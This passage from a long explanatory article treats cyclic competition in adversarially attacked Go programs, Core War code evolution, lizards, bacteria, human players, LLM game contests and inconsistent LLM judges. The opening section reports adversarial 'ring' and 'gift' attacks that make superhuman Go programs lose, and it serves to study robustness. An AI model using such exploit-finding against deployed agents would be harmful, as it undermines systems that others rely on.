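| Practice positions (May 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
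| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped somewhat. The attacker trained from an early checkpoint against the nine-round defence almost always lost when the program searched more deeply. But every defended program still often lost to at least one new attack, and training these attackers usually took only a fraction of the computation used to train the program. In the "gift" attack, which was a new kind, the program gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

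Over the nine rounds, attackers and defenders made progress rather than cycling, since each could generally beat its opponents from all earlier rounds. The defenders learned each version of the ring but not the general lesson, which human players pick up easily. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, which limited how many the defenders could practise on.

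Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the mistake. An agent that trains only against itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake. They suggest that PSRO might discover such attacks and train agents to resist them, but they did not test this. The exploiters in the AlphaStar league found some weaknesses but not all of them, which is reason for some hope and some caution.

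### Digital Red Queen

More recent experiments use language models to write the strategies as computer code. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) does this with a method from the PSRO family. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, named after the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their rivals.

The programs compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. A battle between N programs distributes N points evenly over time, and the programs still running at each moment share the points for that moment. A program therefore scores more by surviving longer and by eliminating others.

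The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes some programs and then repeatedly modifies them. The search sorts the results by how much memory they use and how many parallel processes they start, and keeps the best program of each type, so weak but unusual programs can survive long enough to lead to better ones. When Kumar and colleagues removed the sorting and kept only the best program overall, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

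They first evolved one program against each of 294 human-written opponents. Of these opponents, 283 lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the 294 on average. Most had learned to beat one particular opponent. A program written by the language model without any evolution beat only 1.7%.

In the main experiment, each round evolved a new program to beat the winners of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran the experiment 96 times from different starting programs and varied how many past winners each new program had to face. They then tested the winners against 317 human-written programs not used in training. Winners from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these programs. One program, which the researchers selected as an example, beat 80% of them.

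The winners from separate runs also became more similar in which opponents they did well against, although their code did not become more similar. If the same happened among AI agents, a strategy could become common because separate developers found it independently. However, the tendency was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. All 96 runs also used the same language model and scoring rule, whereas separate developers might use different ones.

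Kumar and colleagues also counted cycles of three among the winners. When each new program faced up to ten past winners instead of only the latest one, the total number of cycles fell by 77%. This is direct evidence that training against old opponents reduces cycling but does not eliminate it. Part of the drop may instead come from ties, because programs that behave alike may tie more often, and three programs that tie do not form a cycle.

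Programs that faced only the latest winner also became better at beating human opponents over the rounds, despite cycling. Core War strategies can evidently be ranked well enough for training to make progress, even though some beat each other in cycles. However, these runs kept some memory of earlier rounds, because the search in each round started with all the past winners.

### Training by separate owners

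In all these experiments, changing the opponents changed what the agents learned. In each, a single developer or research team chose the opponents, kept the old agents and decided what counted as success. In an agent ecosystem, each owner would train against whichever agents it could observe or obtain, and nobody would have to preserve strategies that had gone out of use. An owner could save copies or records of past rivals to train against, but might not have access to the most important ones.

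Owners would also have different reasons for finding weaknesses. AlphaStar's exploiters helped the main agents, which learned from every defeat. A trader who found a similar weakness in a rival's agent could keep it secret and continue to profit from it.

The experiments with StarCraft, Go and Core War also cannot show collective loss, because StarCraft and Go are zero-sum, and in Core War the total score is fixed as long as at least one program is running.

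In general-sum games, the methods that prevent cycles may lead to an undesirable equilibrium. In the stag hunt described earlier, suppose PSRO starts with an agent that chooses at random. Against this agent, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3, so PSRO adds a hare hunter. In the equilibrium of the new table, everyone hunts hare. The best reply to hare is also hare, so training stops with everyone earning 3 instead of 4.

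Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A-PSRO*, found that several existing methods often got stuck in worse equilibria in a larger version of the stag hunt. Their own method consistently reached the best equilibrium. It scores a strategy by what it would earn against the other player's best reply. By this measure, hunting stag is worth 4 and hunting hare 3, so the agents learn to hunt stag.

The same measure would not help in the donation game. The best reply to a helper there is not to help, so helping is worth −0.1 and not helping is worth 0, and the agents would still learn not to help. In the stag hunt, Hu and colleagues could choose the training goal for every player, but separate owners would have to adopt such a goal on their own, and an owner whose agent hunts stag while the others still hunt hare earns nothing.

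## Cycles in animals, microbes and human players

People wrote the rules of the game in the training experiments, but biologists have to work out from observation which types of lizard or bacteria beat which others. Their studies also show what happens to cycles when the weather changes, genes mutate or a new type arrives.

### The side-blotched lizard

Male side-blotched lizards, which live in the western United States and Mexico, have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and defend large territories with many females. Blue males defend smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males look like females, defend no territory and sneak into other males' territories. Orange males dominate their blue neighbours, but they can't watch a whole large territory, so yellow males do well against them. Sneaking works less well against blue males, who stay close to their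 mates.

Sinervo and Lively studied these lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California from 1990 to 1995. Hilbe (2025), in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*, reproduces their 1996 report, which describes one full turn of the cycle:

| Year | Colour at a high | Males mapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Blue | 62 |
| 1992 | Orange | 127 |
| 1993 | Yellow | 105 |
| 1994 | Yellow | 116 |
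| 1995 | Blue | 74 |

Each colour gave way to the one that beats it. Sinervo and Lively also counted the females living within each male's range. In 1993, an orange male had 1.10 more females to himself for each blue neighbour. In 1992, a yellow male's share of the females living on several males' ranges rose by 0.54 for each orange neighbour, and a blue male's share rose by 0.25 for each yellow neighbour. But in 1992 and 1993 no colour had a clear advantage overall.

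A single turn is not enough to show what kind of cycle this is, because the first turn can look much the same whether a population spirals inward, circles forever or spirals outward.

### An equilibrium that moves with the weather

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, used a longer record of the same population, up to 2013, and data from an experiment. In 1999, researchers had released laboratory-bred lizards on three other outcrops, each with a different mix of colour genes. Orange made up 52% of these genes on one outcrop, blue 44% on another and yellow 56% on the third. Friedman and colleagues looked for the payoff table that best explained the yearly changes in all four populations under the replicator equation.

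In this table, each colour was still the best reply to the one it was supposed to beat. But each colour did worst against itself, so when one colour was common, both of the others gained on it. In the earlier notation for rock, paper, scissors, this makes the penalty for losing, b, negative and therefore always smaller than the gain from winning, a, so the population spirals inward. Friedman and colleagues calculated an equilibrium of 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. In a constant environment, even a very lopsided population would come close to it within five to eight years.

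The real populations kept oscillating, with a period of four to five years. Friedman and colleagues propose that hot summers and crowding change the payoffs, which moves the equilibrium. In many years it moved so far that one colour had no share in it. The lizards were always adjusting to conditions that had already changed. The four outcrops had similar weather, which would also explain why their cycles synchronised in less than ten years, although they had started far apart.

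Earlier studies had found a different payoff table, in which a common colour lost ground to only one of its rivals. Those studies counted the offspring each male fathered, whereas Friedman and colleagues counted males that survived to adulthood. How success is measured can therefore change the structure of the game. This matters because, as Sinervo and Calsbeek (2006) explain in *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, an advantage that grows as a type becomes common pushes a cycle outward, while an advantage for rare types pulls it inward.

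### Two inherited types instead of three

Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, examined the stretch of DNA most closely linked to throat colour in 109 males. They found only two versions, orange and blue, whereas all of the work described above had assumed that the three colours came from three versions of one gene. All 44 orange males had two copies of the orange version. Of the 45 blue males, 42 had at least one copy of the blue version, and so did 16 of the 20 yellow males.

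Most yellow males therefore seem to be genetically blue. Corl and colleagues suggest that a male with the blue version who fails to get a territory turns yellow and sneaks instead. Some yellow males turn blue late in the season, usually when a territory becomes free. Fourteen years of field surveys also fit this explanation. Blue and yellow males tended to be common in the same years, and both were scarce when orange was common. If all three colours were inherited, the correlation between the frequencies of any two should have been weak and negative.

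The payoffs and shares that Friedman and colleagues estimated are now less certain, because they rest on the old genetics. The new genetics also helps explain how the cycle has lasted. Corl and colleagues simulated populations of 100 lizards for 1,000 generations. With three inherited colours, the population lost at least one version of the gene in 91% of the runs. With two versions, and 40% of the genetically blue males turning yellow, it lost one in 3% of the runs. It never lost one when the males split between blue and yellow in the best proportion for the current number of orange males, but orange took over if too few males turned yellow.

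The two-version model also came closer to the observed speed. One variant cycled every six generations, compared with 44 for the three-version model and about five in nature, where most lizards live for only a year. Other variants settled down without cycling, so the match depends on the model's details.

A male that can turn yellow responds to the competition within his own lifetime, and sneaking can't die out as long as the blue version of the gene survives. This flexibility may also explain how such a cycle begins. If paper appears in a population of rock, it eliminates rock before scissors can evolve, but when one gene produces two strategies, both appear at the same time.

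### How common cycles are, and how a newcomer can end them

Biologists disagree about how often such cycles occur. Sinervo and Calsbeek analysed four species with three mating types, found cyclic payoffs in three of the species, and concluded that such dynamics are common in nature. Corl and colleagues consider known examples rare. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* describes cycles as apparently rare in animals, more common in plants and widespread in microbes, which have large populations and mutate often.

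Part of the disagreement is about definitions. One of Sinervo and Calsbeek's examples is a damselfly with three types of female. Males probably learn to look for and harass whichever type is common, so rare types have more offspring. This protects all three types whether or not they also beat each other in a cycle, so their survival doesn't by itself show that a cycle is protecting them.

This kind of protection can fail when a new type appears. Common wall lizards kept several throat colours for millions of years, apparently because each colour did better when it was rare. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (2026) reports that a new form of the lizard is now eliminating this variety. The new form is unusually aggressive and is spreading from the region around Rome, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Hulk’ wall lizards cause millions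 of years of color diversity to disappear* (2026). A comparison of 220 populations showed that yellow and orange throats disappear where it arrives, leaving mostly or only white ones. The genetic data suggest that the new form changes how males compete for mates.

Nobody has shown that the wall lizard's colours formed a cycle, but the case matters for any population that newcomers can enter. According to the theory described earlier, newcomers can save a cycle if they keep bringing back strategies that have become rare. A newcomer with a strategy new to the population can instead end the cycle.

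### Bacteria on a plate and in a flask

Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* make a toxin called colicin. In 2002, a team from Stanford and Yale universities grew a toxin-producing strain with a strain sensitive to the toxin and a strain resistant to it. Producers kill sensitive cells. Sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, because the mutation that keeps the toxin out also makes it harder to absorb nutrients. Resistant cells outgrow producers, because making the toxin slows the producers' growth. In liquid, resistant cells multiplied at 59% of the rate of sensitive cells and 1.9 times the rate of producers.

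The team grew the three strains for a week, or about 66 generations, moving a sample to fresh food every day. They did this in three environments:

| Environment | How the cells mixed | Strains left after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Still plate | Cells stayed beside their neighbours, and each transfer preserved the pattern | All three |
| Shaken flask | Constantly | Resistant only |
| Mixed plate | Once a day, during the transfer | Resistant only |

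In the flask, the producers' toxin reached sensitive cells everywhere and soon wiped them out. With no sensitive cells left to outgrow them, the resistant cells then displaced the producers. As the theory predicts, the loss of one strategy led to the loss of a second. But the population never completed a cycle, so the experiment can't show whether it was spiralling outward or was too unbalanced from the start.

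On the still plate, each strain formed patches and competed with the others along the borders. Producers advanced into sensitive patches, and resistant cells advanced into producers' patches. The advance of sensitive cells into resistant patches was not visible because the two strains looked equally dense, but the number of sensitive cells did not steadily fall. A strain could lose one area while gaining another, and no strain could reach all the cells it could displace at once. In the team's computer model, the three strains also coexisted when cells interacted only with their eight nearest neighbours, but not when they interacted with the whole grid.

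Local contact also helps toxin producers when they are rare. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, explains that when a producer kills a competitor in a well-mixed liquid, other strains share the benefit, but only the producer bears the burden of making the toxin. On a surface, the producer can grow into the adjacent space that the dead cells leave.

The replicator equation leaves out this effect of location. The plate as a whole stayed fairly balanced even though individual spots kept changing hands.

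### When the weakest strain wins

Local contact doesn't guarantee that all strategies survive. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) point out that a week is too short to judge long-term coexistence. They engineered three *E. coli* strains, Red, Green and Blue, each with its own toxin, and grew them on plates for up to 30 days. In contests between pairs, Red eliminated Green in less than five days, Green eliminated Blue in six, and Blue eliminated Red in seven.

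The researchers scattered the three strains over plates at five different densities. Blue, which had the weakest toxin, took over at four. At the fifth, where a small patch of Green happened to escape Red's first attack, all three strains survived the full 30 days. Blue also won when a robot placed the strains in a regular grid.

Blue won because Red quickly killed Green, the only strain that could kill Blue. Blue then had plenty of time to eliminate Red. To check that the weak toxin was responsible, Liao and colleagues reversed the cycle, so that Red attacked Blue, Blue attacked Green and Green attacked Red. Blue won again, because its weak attack let Green spread and eliminate Red. Blue then slowly displaced Green.

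When strategies form a ranking, the one with the largest advantage usually spreads fastest and wins. In this cycle, a large advantage was a handicap, because Red destroyed the strain that was suppressing Red's enemy. In simulations with other toxin strengths, however, the strain with the intermediate toxin sometimes won, or all three survived. The strongest strain won only if it started in the centre of a ring-shaped pattern, where it was shielded from its enemy.

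Two biologists at Yale tested the original cycle in mice. They kept 36 mice in 12 cages of three and gave each mouse in a cage a different strain. Over about 12 weeks, the strains displaced one another in the predicted order, but by the seventh week the producers had disappeared from all but two cages. Individual mice lost strain diversity quickly, cages more slowly and the experiment as a whole most slowly, which again suggests that separate local populations delay the loss. A second experiment, with a different toxin, didn't provide enough evidence that sensitive bacteria displace resistant ones. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reported that some researchers were not yet convinced.

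### Cycles among human players

People can change strategy from one round to the next, but they choose so erratically that cycles are hard to detect. Wang and Yao (2021), in *Human Social Cycling Spectrum*, looked for cycles in data from six experiments with a zero-sum game that O'Neill introduced in 1987. Two players each pick one of four moves. The first player wins if both pick move 1, or if they pick two different moves from the other three. Otherwise the second player wins. At equilibrium, both players choose move 1 in 40% of rounds and each of the other moves in 20%.

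O'Neill's experiment became known as early evidence that people's choices can match a Nash equilibrium. But the match is in long-run averages, which can fit the equilibrium even if behaviour cycles. If the second players start using move 1 more than 40% of the time, the first players do better by using it more too. The second players then avoid it, the first players give it up in turn, and it becomes safe for the second players again.

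The replicator equation predicts endless circling in this game and how strong the cycle should be for each pair of moves. In the main cycle, the link between the two sides' use of move 1 should be the strongest. The link between move 1 on one side and any other move on the other side should be a third as strong, and the links between the remaining moves a ninth as strong. Wang and Yao found this pattern in the data. They also note that other researchers had already detected cycles among people playing rock, paper, scissors and simpler two-move games.

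This agrees with the prediction for the circling case, but it doesn't rule out an inward spiral. If players constantly make random choices, they keep pushing the population away from its equilibrium, so it can cycle without ever settling. Weather may disturb the lizard population in the same way.

O'Neill's game is zero-sum, so testing for collective loss requires a different game, such as the shared-good game described earlier, in which people can stay out. Corl and colleagues list an experiment with this game, by Semmann and colleagues (2003), among the few examples of rock-paper-scissors dynamics outside the side-blotched lizard. Cycling does not necessarily lower earnings in such games. For example, when losses are larger than wins in rock-paper-scissors, players lose less when most of them choose the same move, so an outward spiral raises their average payoff.

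The biological studies can't settle whether cycling lowers the average payoff either, because most of them track only shares.

### Comparison with AI agents

A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, and living populations have repeatedly violated the assumptions researchers made. The yellow lizards turned out not to be a separate inherited type. The team from Stanford and Yale stopped its experiment after a week, partly because sensitive bacteria were mutating into new resistant ones, which its model did not allow. Models of AI agents probably have similar gaps, since markets also change and new strategies appear.

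The bacterial experiments are most relevant to how widely agents interact. If any AI agent can deal with any other, the population resembles the flask. Markets separated by language, law or industry would be more like patches on a plate. But the mixed plate suggests that separate markets may not be enough to preserve a mix of strategies. Its cells fought and grew beside their neighbours all day and mixed only during the daily transfer, yet two of the three strains still disappeared. Similarly, agents might trade only in local markets while their owners copy successful strategies from anywhere in the world. A new model that every owner can adopt on release day could then remove much of the protection that separate markets provide.

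Natural cycles are a poor guide to how fast AI agents would cycle. One cycle takes the lizards about five years, whereas an owner can change an agent's instructions between two deals. Developers can also study a successful rival and design a counter to it, without waiting for a chance mutation. This could speed up the cycle, or end it if someone finds a strategy that beats all the others. But a strategy that dies out can return, because a developer can restore an old version from storage.

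The lizards and bacteria also had only three strategies each, and a bacterium can't switch to another strain's strategy when it starts losing. A language-model agent may be more flexible, like a genetically blue lizard, and bargain hard with one partner but cooperate with another. The simulations by Corl and colleagues suggest that this flexibility could preserve a rarely used strategy within a common type of agent. But if owners replaced that type, several strategies could disappear at once.

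## Contests between language models and the rankings drawn from them

Researchers now have language models play against each other, which produces payoff tables for agents that people use. Most users see only a ranking made from such a table, and a model near the top can still lose to particular rivals.

### How an advantage grows during a chess game

*Game Arena* covers models that were available in February 2026, which newer generations have since surpassed. In its chess contest, each of 11 models played 40 games against every other model. On each turn, a model receives the position and the moves so far and replies with its next move. It loses if it gives four illegal moves in a row.

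Gemini 3 Pro finished first with a rating of 1325, and DeepSeek V3.2 finished last with 0. Under Elo's formula, this gap means Gemini 3 Pro would score more than 99.9% against DeepSeek. Its lead over Gemini 3 Flash was only 28 points, an expected score of 54%. Forty games are too few to confirm such a small difference.

The designers used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate each side's chance of winning throughout the game. The models were roughly even in the opening. The stronger model pulled ahead in the middle of the game, and by the end Gemini 3 Pro was almost certain to beat most opponents. Only Gemini 3 Flash stayed roughly level with it.

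The curves alone can't show snowballing, although they resemble it. Stockfish evaluates the position without considering who is playing, so its estimate starts near 50% and ends at the actual result. A stronger player's average curve must therefore climb from about 50% to its final score, even if an early lead doesn't help that player gain more. A better test would be to give one of two equally strong models an extra pawn and measure whether the lead grows.

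In chess, a lead could grow because the losing player attempts more illegal moves. DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five extra attempts per game to find legal moves. Weaker models typically made only 10% to 20% of their extra attempts in the first half of the game. A common mistake was to leave the king under attack. A player in check has fewer legal moves, so a bad position may cause more errors. But positions also become more complicated and less familiar as a game goes on, whoever is winning, and the designers favour this explanation.

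All the models tended to play the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. When the designers started the games from 20 popular openings instead, the two Gemini models swapped places in the ranking, which otherwise stayed the same. The stronger models' advantage therefore did not depend on a familiar opening.

### Werewolf: cycles that disappear with more games

In Werewolf, eight players with secret roles talk and vote. Two are werewolves, who choose a victim each night. The other six, including a Seer and a Doctor, try to identify the werewolves and vote them out. The Seer can learn one player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect one player. Eight models played 31,472 games, and the designers counted how often each model won when another lost.

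The results formed a ranking with no cycles, with Gemini 3 Pro first and GPT-5 mini last. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while samples as large as the full set averaged only 0.047. Cycles caused by different styles of play should become clearer with more games. These nearly disappeared, so they were probably chance reversals between models of similar strength, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which had Elo ratings of 124 and 122.

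However, the count is not very sensitive to real cycles, because six other players also affect each result and dilute any special advantage one model has over another. The designers also compared pairs of models as teams, but 48% of the possible comparisons between teams never occurred, and the results were inconclusive.

The designers found one strategy that was too strong. The Seer could reveal itself at once, and the Doctor could then protect it every night. The werewolves had no good reply, so only a change in the rules could weaken the strategy. In a test under the standard rules, with Gemini 3 Pro playing all eight roles, the villagers won 73% of the games. After the designers changed several rules, for example forbidding the Doctor to protect the same player twice in a row, the villagers' share fell to 57%.

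### Poker: winning matches and winning chips

In the poker contest, each pair of models played 20,000 hands in sessions of 100. The models played every set of cards twice, swapping hands the second time, which reduced the effect of luck. The designers measured winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.

GPT-5 mini finished last of ten models, losing 95 big blinds per 100 hands. Yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. It lost to the other seven models by wide margins.

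A player can win most matches and still lose chips. A model that wins 65 of 100 matches by 20 big blinds each and loses the other 35 by 100 each gains 1,300 big blinds and loses 3,500, so it ends up 2,200 behind. GPT-5 mini's total covers all nine opponents, so it may not have lost chips to the two Gemini models in this way. It could have made a profit against them and lost much more to the others.

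Differences in style probably explain GPT-5 mini's two wins. When it acted first, it raised with 98% of its hands. The two models it beat, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, folded to such raises most often, at 44% and 34% of the time over the whole contest, while the other seven opponents folded between 8% and 24% of the time. Constant raising wins many small pots from a cautious player but loses chips to one who often calls or re-raises.

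GPT-5 mini could be part of a cycle. It beat both Gemini models and lost to the other seven models, so a cycle exists if either Gemini model beat one of those seven. That model would have to be one of the two Claude models, one of the two Grok models or DeepSeek, because GPT-5.2 won every pairing and o3 lost only to GPT-5.2. None of the individual results that the designers discuss completes a cycle. The closest are o3's narrow win over Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus's win over Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet tied with o3.

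GPT-5.2 won the most chips and won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent, so no cycle can include it. If users chose from these ten models by their results against each other, GPT-5.2 would take over, even though hidden information, such as poker players' cards, tends to leave room for counter-strategies. But ten general-purpose models are a small sample, and none was built to beat GPT-5.2. The Go programs described earlier also looked unbeatable until researchers trained an agent to attack them.

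A very weak player also inflates the others' results. Winnings in poker sum to zero, so the 95 big blinds that GPT-5 mini lost equal the combined net gain of the other nine. If each opponent took the same amount from it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average would fall from 12.8 to 2.6 big blinds once GPT-5 mini left. Grok 4's result may depend on GPT-5 mini even more, because it finished third in chips but won only three of its nine pairings. One of those was against GPT-5 mini, where it won 90% of the matches. If users dropped losing models, GPT-5 mini would go first, and the results of models that had profited from it would then fall.

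The order of the models also changes from game to game:

| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands | Position in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 5 |

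A model that took over one kind of task might not take over another, unless users wanted a single model for everything.

### Rock, paper, scissors against people and programs

A player who predicts the opponent's next move can win consistently at rock, paper, scissors, even though no move can take over. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how 411 people and four language models played the game. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, all with patterns that an attentive opponent could exploit.

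Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the programs with fixed rules. They found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B, an open model, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Neither people nor models could exploit the most complex of these programs.

Wang and colleagues then searched for short computer programs that would predict each player's choices. The best simple program for people counted how often the opponent had made each move. The programs for the Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT 5.1 used a still more detailed record. The programs fit the behaviour well, but this doesn't prove that the models or people reason in this way.

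Older models were less flexible. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 against two programs, each of which followed its rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss:

| Program's rule | People's wins minus losses | Models' wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after winning; after losing, play what beats your last move | +2.0 | +4.5 |
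| After winning, play what your last move beats; repeat after losing | +6.4 | −6.4 |

One habit can explain both of the models' results. After losing, many models switched to the move that their last move would have beaten. For example, a model that plays paper and loses to scissors switches to rock. The first program repeats scissors, so the model wins. The second program switches from scissors to paper, so the model loses again, and it keeps losing as long as it follows the habit. People changed their habits to suit the opponent, but the models hardly did.

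The two studies used different programs and game lengths, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much models improved. But together they show that some players can still be better than others in a cyclic game. A population of agents might keep cycling among the three moves while agents with better prediction methods replace the rest. Neither study tested this, because both measured success only against fixed programs.

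### When the judge is inconsistent

Chess and poker have rules that determine the winner, but tasks such as writing an email do not, so developers often ask a language model to choose the better of two answers. A cycle in these verdicts may be due more to the judge than to the models it compares.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a language model acting as a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Two older models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared answers that groups of three models gave to the same instructions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared 80 responses in every possible pair.

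| Judge | Share of groups of three with inconsistent verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% |
| JEV | 0.8% |
| Coin tosses, for comparison | 25% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments were close to random. The figure for JEV is not directly comparable, because most groups of three among 80 responses probably contain clear differences in quality, which are easy to judge. GPT-4-Turbo was most inconsistent when the three models were similar in strength.

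One cause is position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second. If a judge that always prefers the first answer sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, its verdicts form a cycle even if the three answers are identical. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, the order of the answers changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of the instructions. Xu and colleagues showed each judge both orders and averaged the results. Compared with choosing the order at random, this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistent verdicts by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

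Presentation order affects a judge's verdict most when the judge is unsure. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the order reversed 37% of the verdicts JEV was least confident in and almost none of those with confidence above 85%. Such uncertain verdicts do little to distort a ranking that combines enough of them. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycle among 20 models.

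The averaged results still didn't fit a single scale, so when a leaderboard compares every model with one fixed opponent, the ranking can depend on which opponent is chosen. Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, each with a different one of the 20 models as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Comparing every model with every other brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

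Some cycles remained even where the order of the answers made no difference. The judge may use a different criterion for each pair, such as accuracy for one and style for another. A judge can also be consistent but wrong, for example if it always chooses the longer answer.

Inconsistency within one set of verdicts also differs from inconsistency between repeated runs. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked three small open models to compare homeless households and emergency patients by how urgently they needed help. These people were not playing against each other, so any cycle had to come from the judge. To measure consistency, they used

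ζ = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of groups of three whose verdicts form a cycle and T_max is the largest number possible. For many items, T_max is about a quarter of all groups of three, so ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share that form cycles. JEV's 0.8% gives a ζ of 0.97, and coin tosses give a ζ near zero.

Of the three models, Llama produced verdicts with the fewest cycles in all four datasets. Qwen's had the most in three of them, yet its final rankings changed least when Pokharel and colleagues repeated the process. A repeatable ranking may therefore still be based on contradictory verdicts.

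### Whether to remove the cycles

If cycles are only errors, removing them should improve a ranking. Huang, Sun and Yang tested this in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), using a newer judge, GPT-5, to compare 20 models. They reworded each of 80 questions in four ways and had the judge compare every pair of models on every version. Versions that produced more cycles gave rankings further from Chatbot Arena's.

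They then kept only the versions with the fewest cycles. The average distance from Chatbot Arena's ranking fell from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed. Filtering helped in five of the eight subjects, including coding and writing, but made the results worse in the humanities. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes combining several judges and giving more weight to verdicts that seem reliable.

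Filtering would also remove any real cycle among the models. The test by Huang and colleagues can't detect this loss, because it compares rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which is a single ordered list and so can't contain a cycle.

Cycles can even appear when neither the models nor the judge are at fault. Suppose three models differ in accuracy, speed and brevity:

| Measure | Best | Second | Worst |
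|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Three models form a cycle when A beats B on two of three measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles in results from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects when it combined accuracy with measures such as response time. A subject counted if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models, which is an easy condition to meet. The three games in the Game Arena table don't produce a cycle, since Gemini 3 Pro beats every other model in both chess and Werewolf.

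The right response to a cycle depends on its cause. Playing more games or repeating the verdicts removes cycles caused by chance, and showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders reduces cycles caused by position bias. When the cycle comes from conflicting measures, someone has to decide which measure matters more. If the models really do counter each other, a better judge won't remove the cycle, and users need to know which rivals their agent will meet.

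### Leaderboards as a selection pressure

A leaderboard can act like the copying rule in a population if users choose the top model and developers imitate it or train for a higher rating. The replicator equation then applies to the ratings people see, even if these differ from the results they would get themselves. For example, Gemini 3 Pro lost far fewer chips at poker overall than GPT-5 mini, so someone comparing their totals would choose Gemini 3 Pro, even though it would lose 65% of matches between the two.

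In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated how ratings might influence developers. Each model had a level of ability in several skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of them. In every round, a developer added the model that would get the highest rating. Under Elo ratings, models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most.

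Suppose coding carries 60% of the weight in the prompts and writing carries 40%. One extra point of coding skill raises a model's average score by 0.6, compared with 0.4 for an extra point of writing skill. Every developer who wants a higher rating therefore works on coding in every round.

Focusing on coding is reasonable if the leaderboard's prompts match what users need. But suppose real demand is 40% coding and 60% writing, and copied prompts have raised coding's share of the leaderboard to 60%. After ten rounds, a developer who has gained ten points of coding skill has provided 4 points of value to the average user, when the same work on writing would have provided 6. A developer who switched to writing while the others stayed with coding would fall in the rankings. If users count as participants, this equilibrium is undesirable, and the leaderboard helps maintain it.

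In the simulation, Liu and colleagues made the specialisation worse by adding prompts that best separated the existing models, as some real benchmarks do. Once the models differed most in one skill, prompts testing that skill separated them best, so the benchmark tested it even more. The advantage of specialising grew over rounds of development, although success in one comparison did not make the next one easier for any model.

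Some signs of this pressure appear outside the simulation. *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) describes organisations submitting models early to Chatbot Arena and warns that simple techniques can manipulate such rankings. Liu and colleagues found that three top models did especially well against other models from the same company. They suggest that companies may choose which models to release by comparing them with their own earlier ones. This would resemble naive self-play and share its weakness. Neither finding shows how many users change models because of a ranking.

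### Ratings that ignore copies

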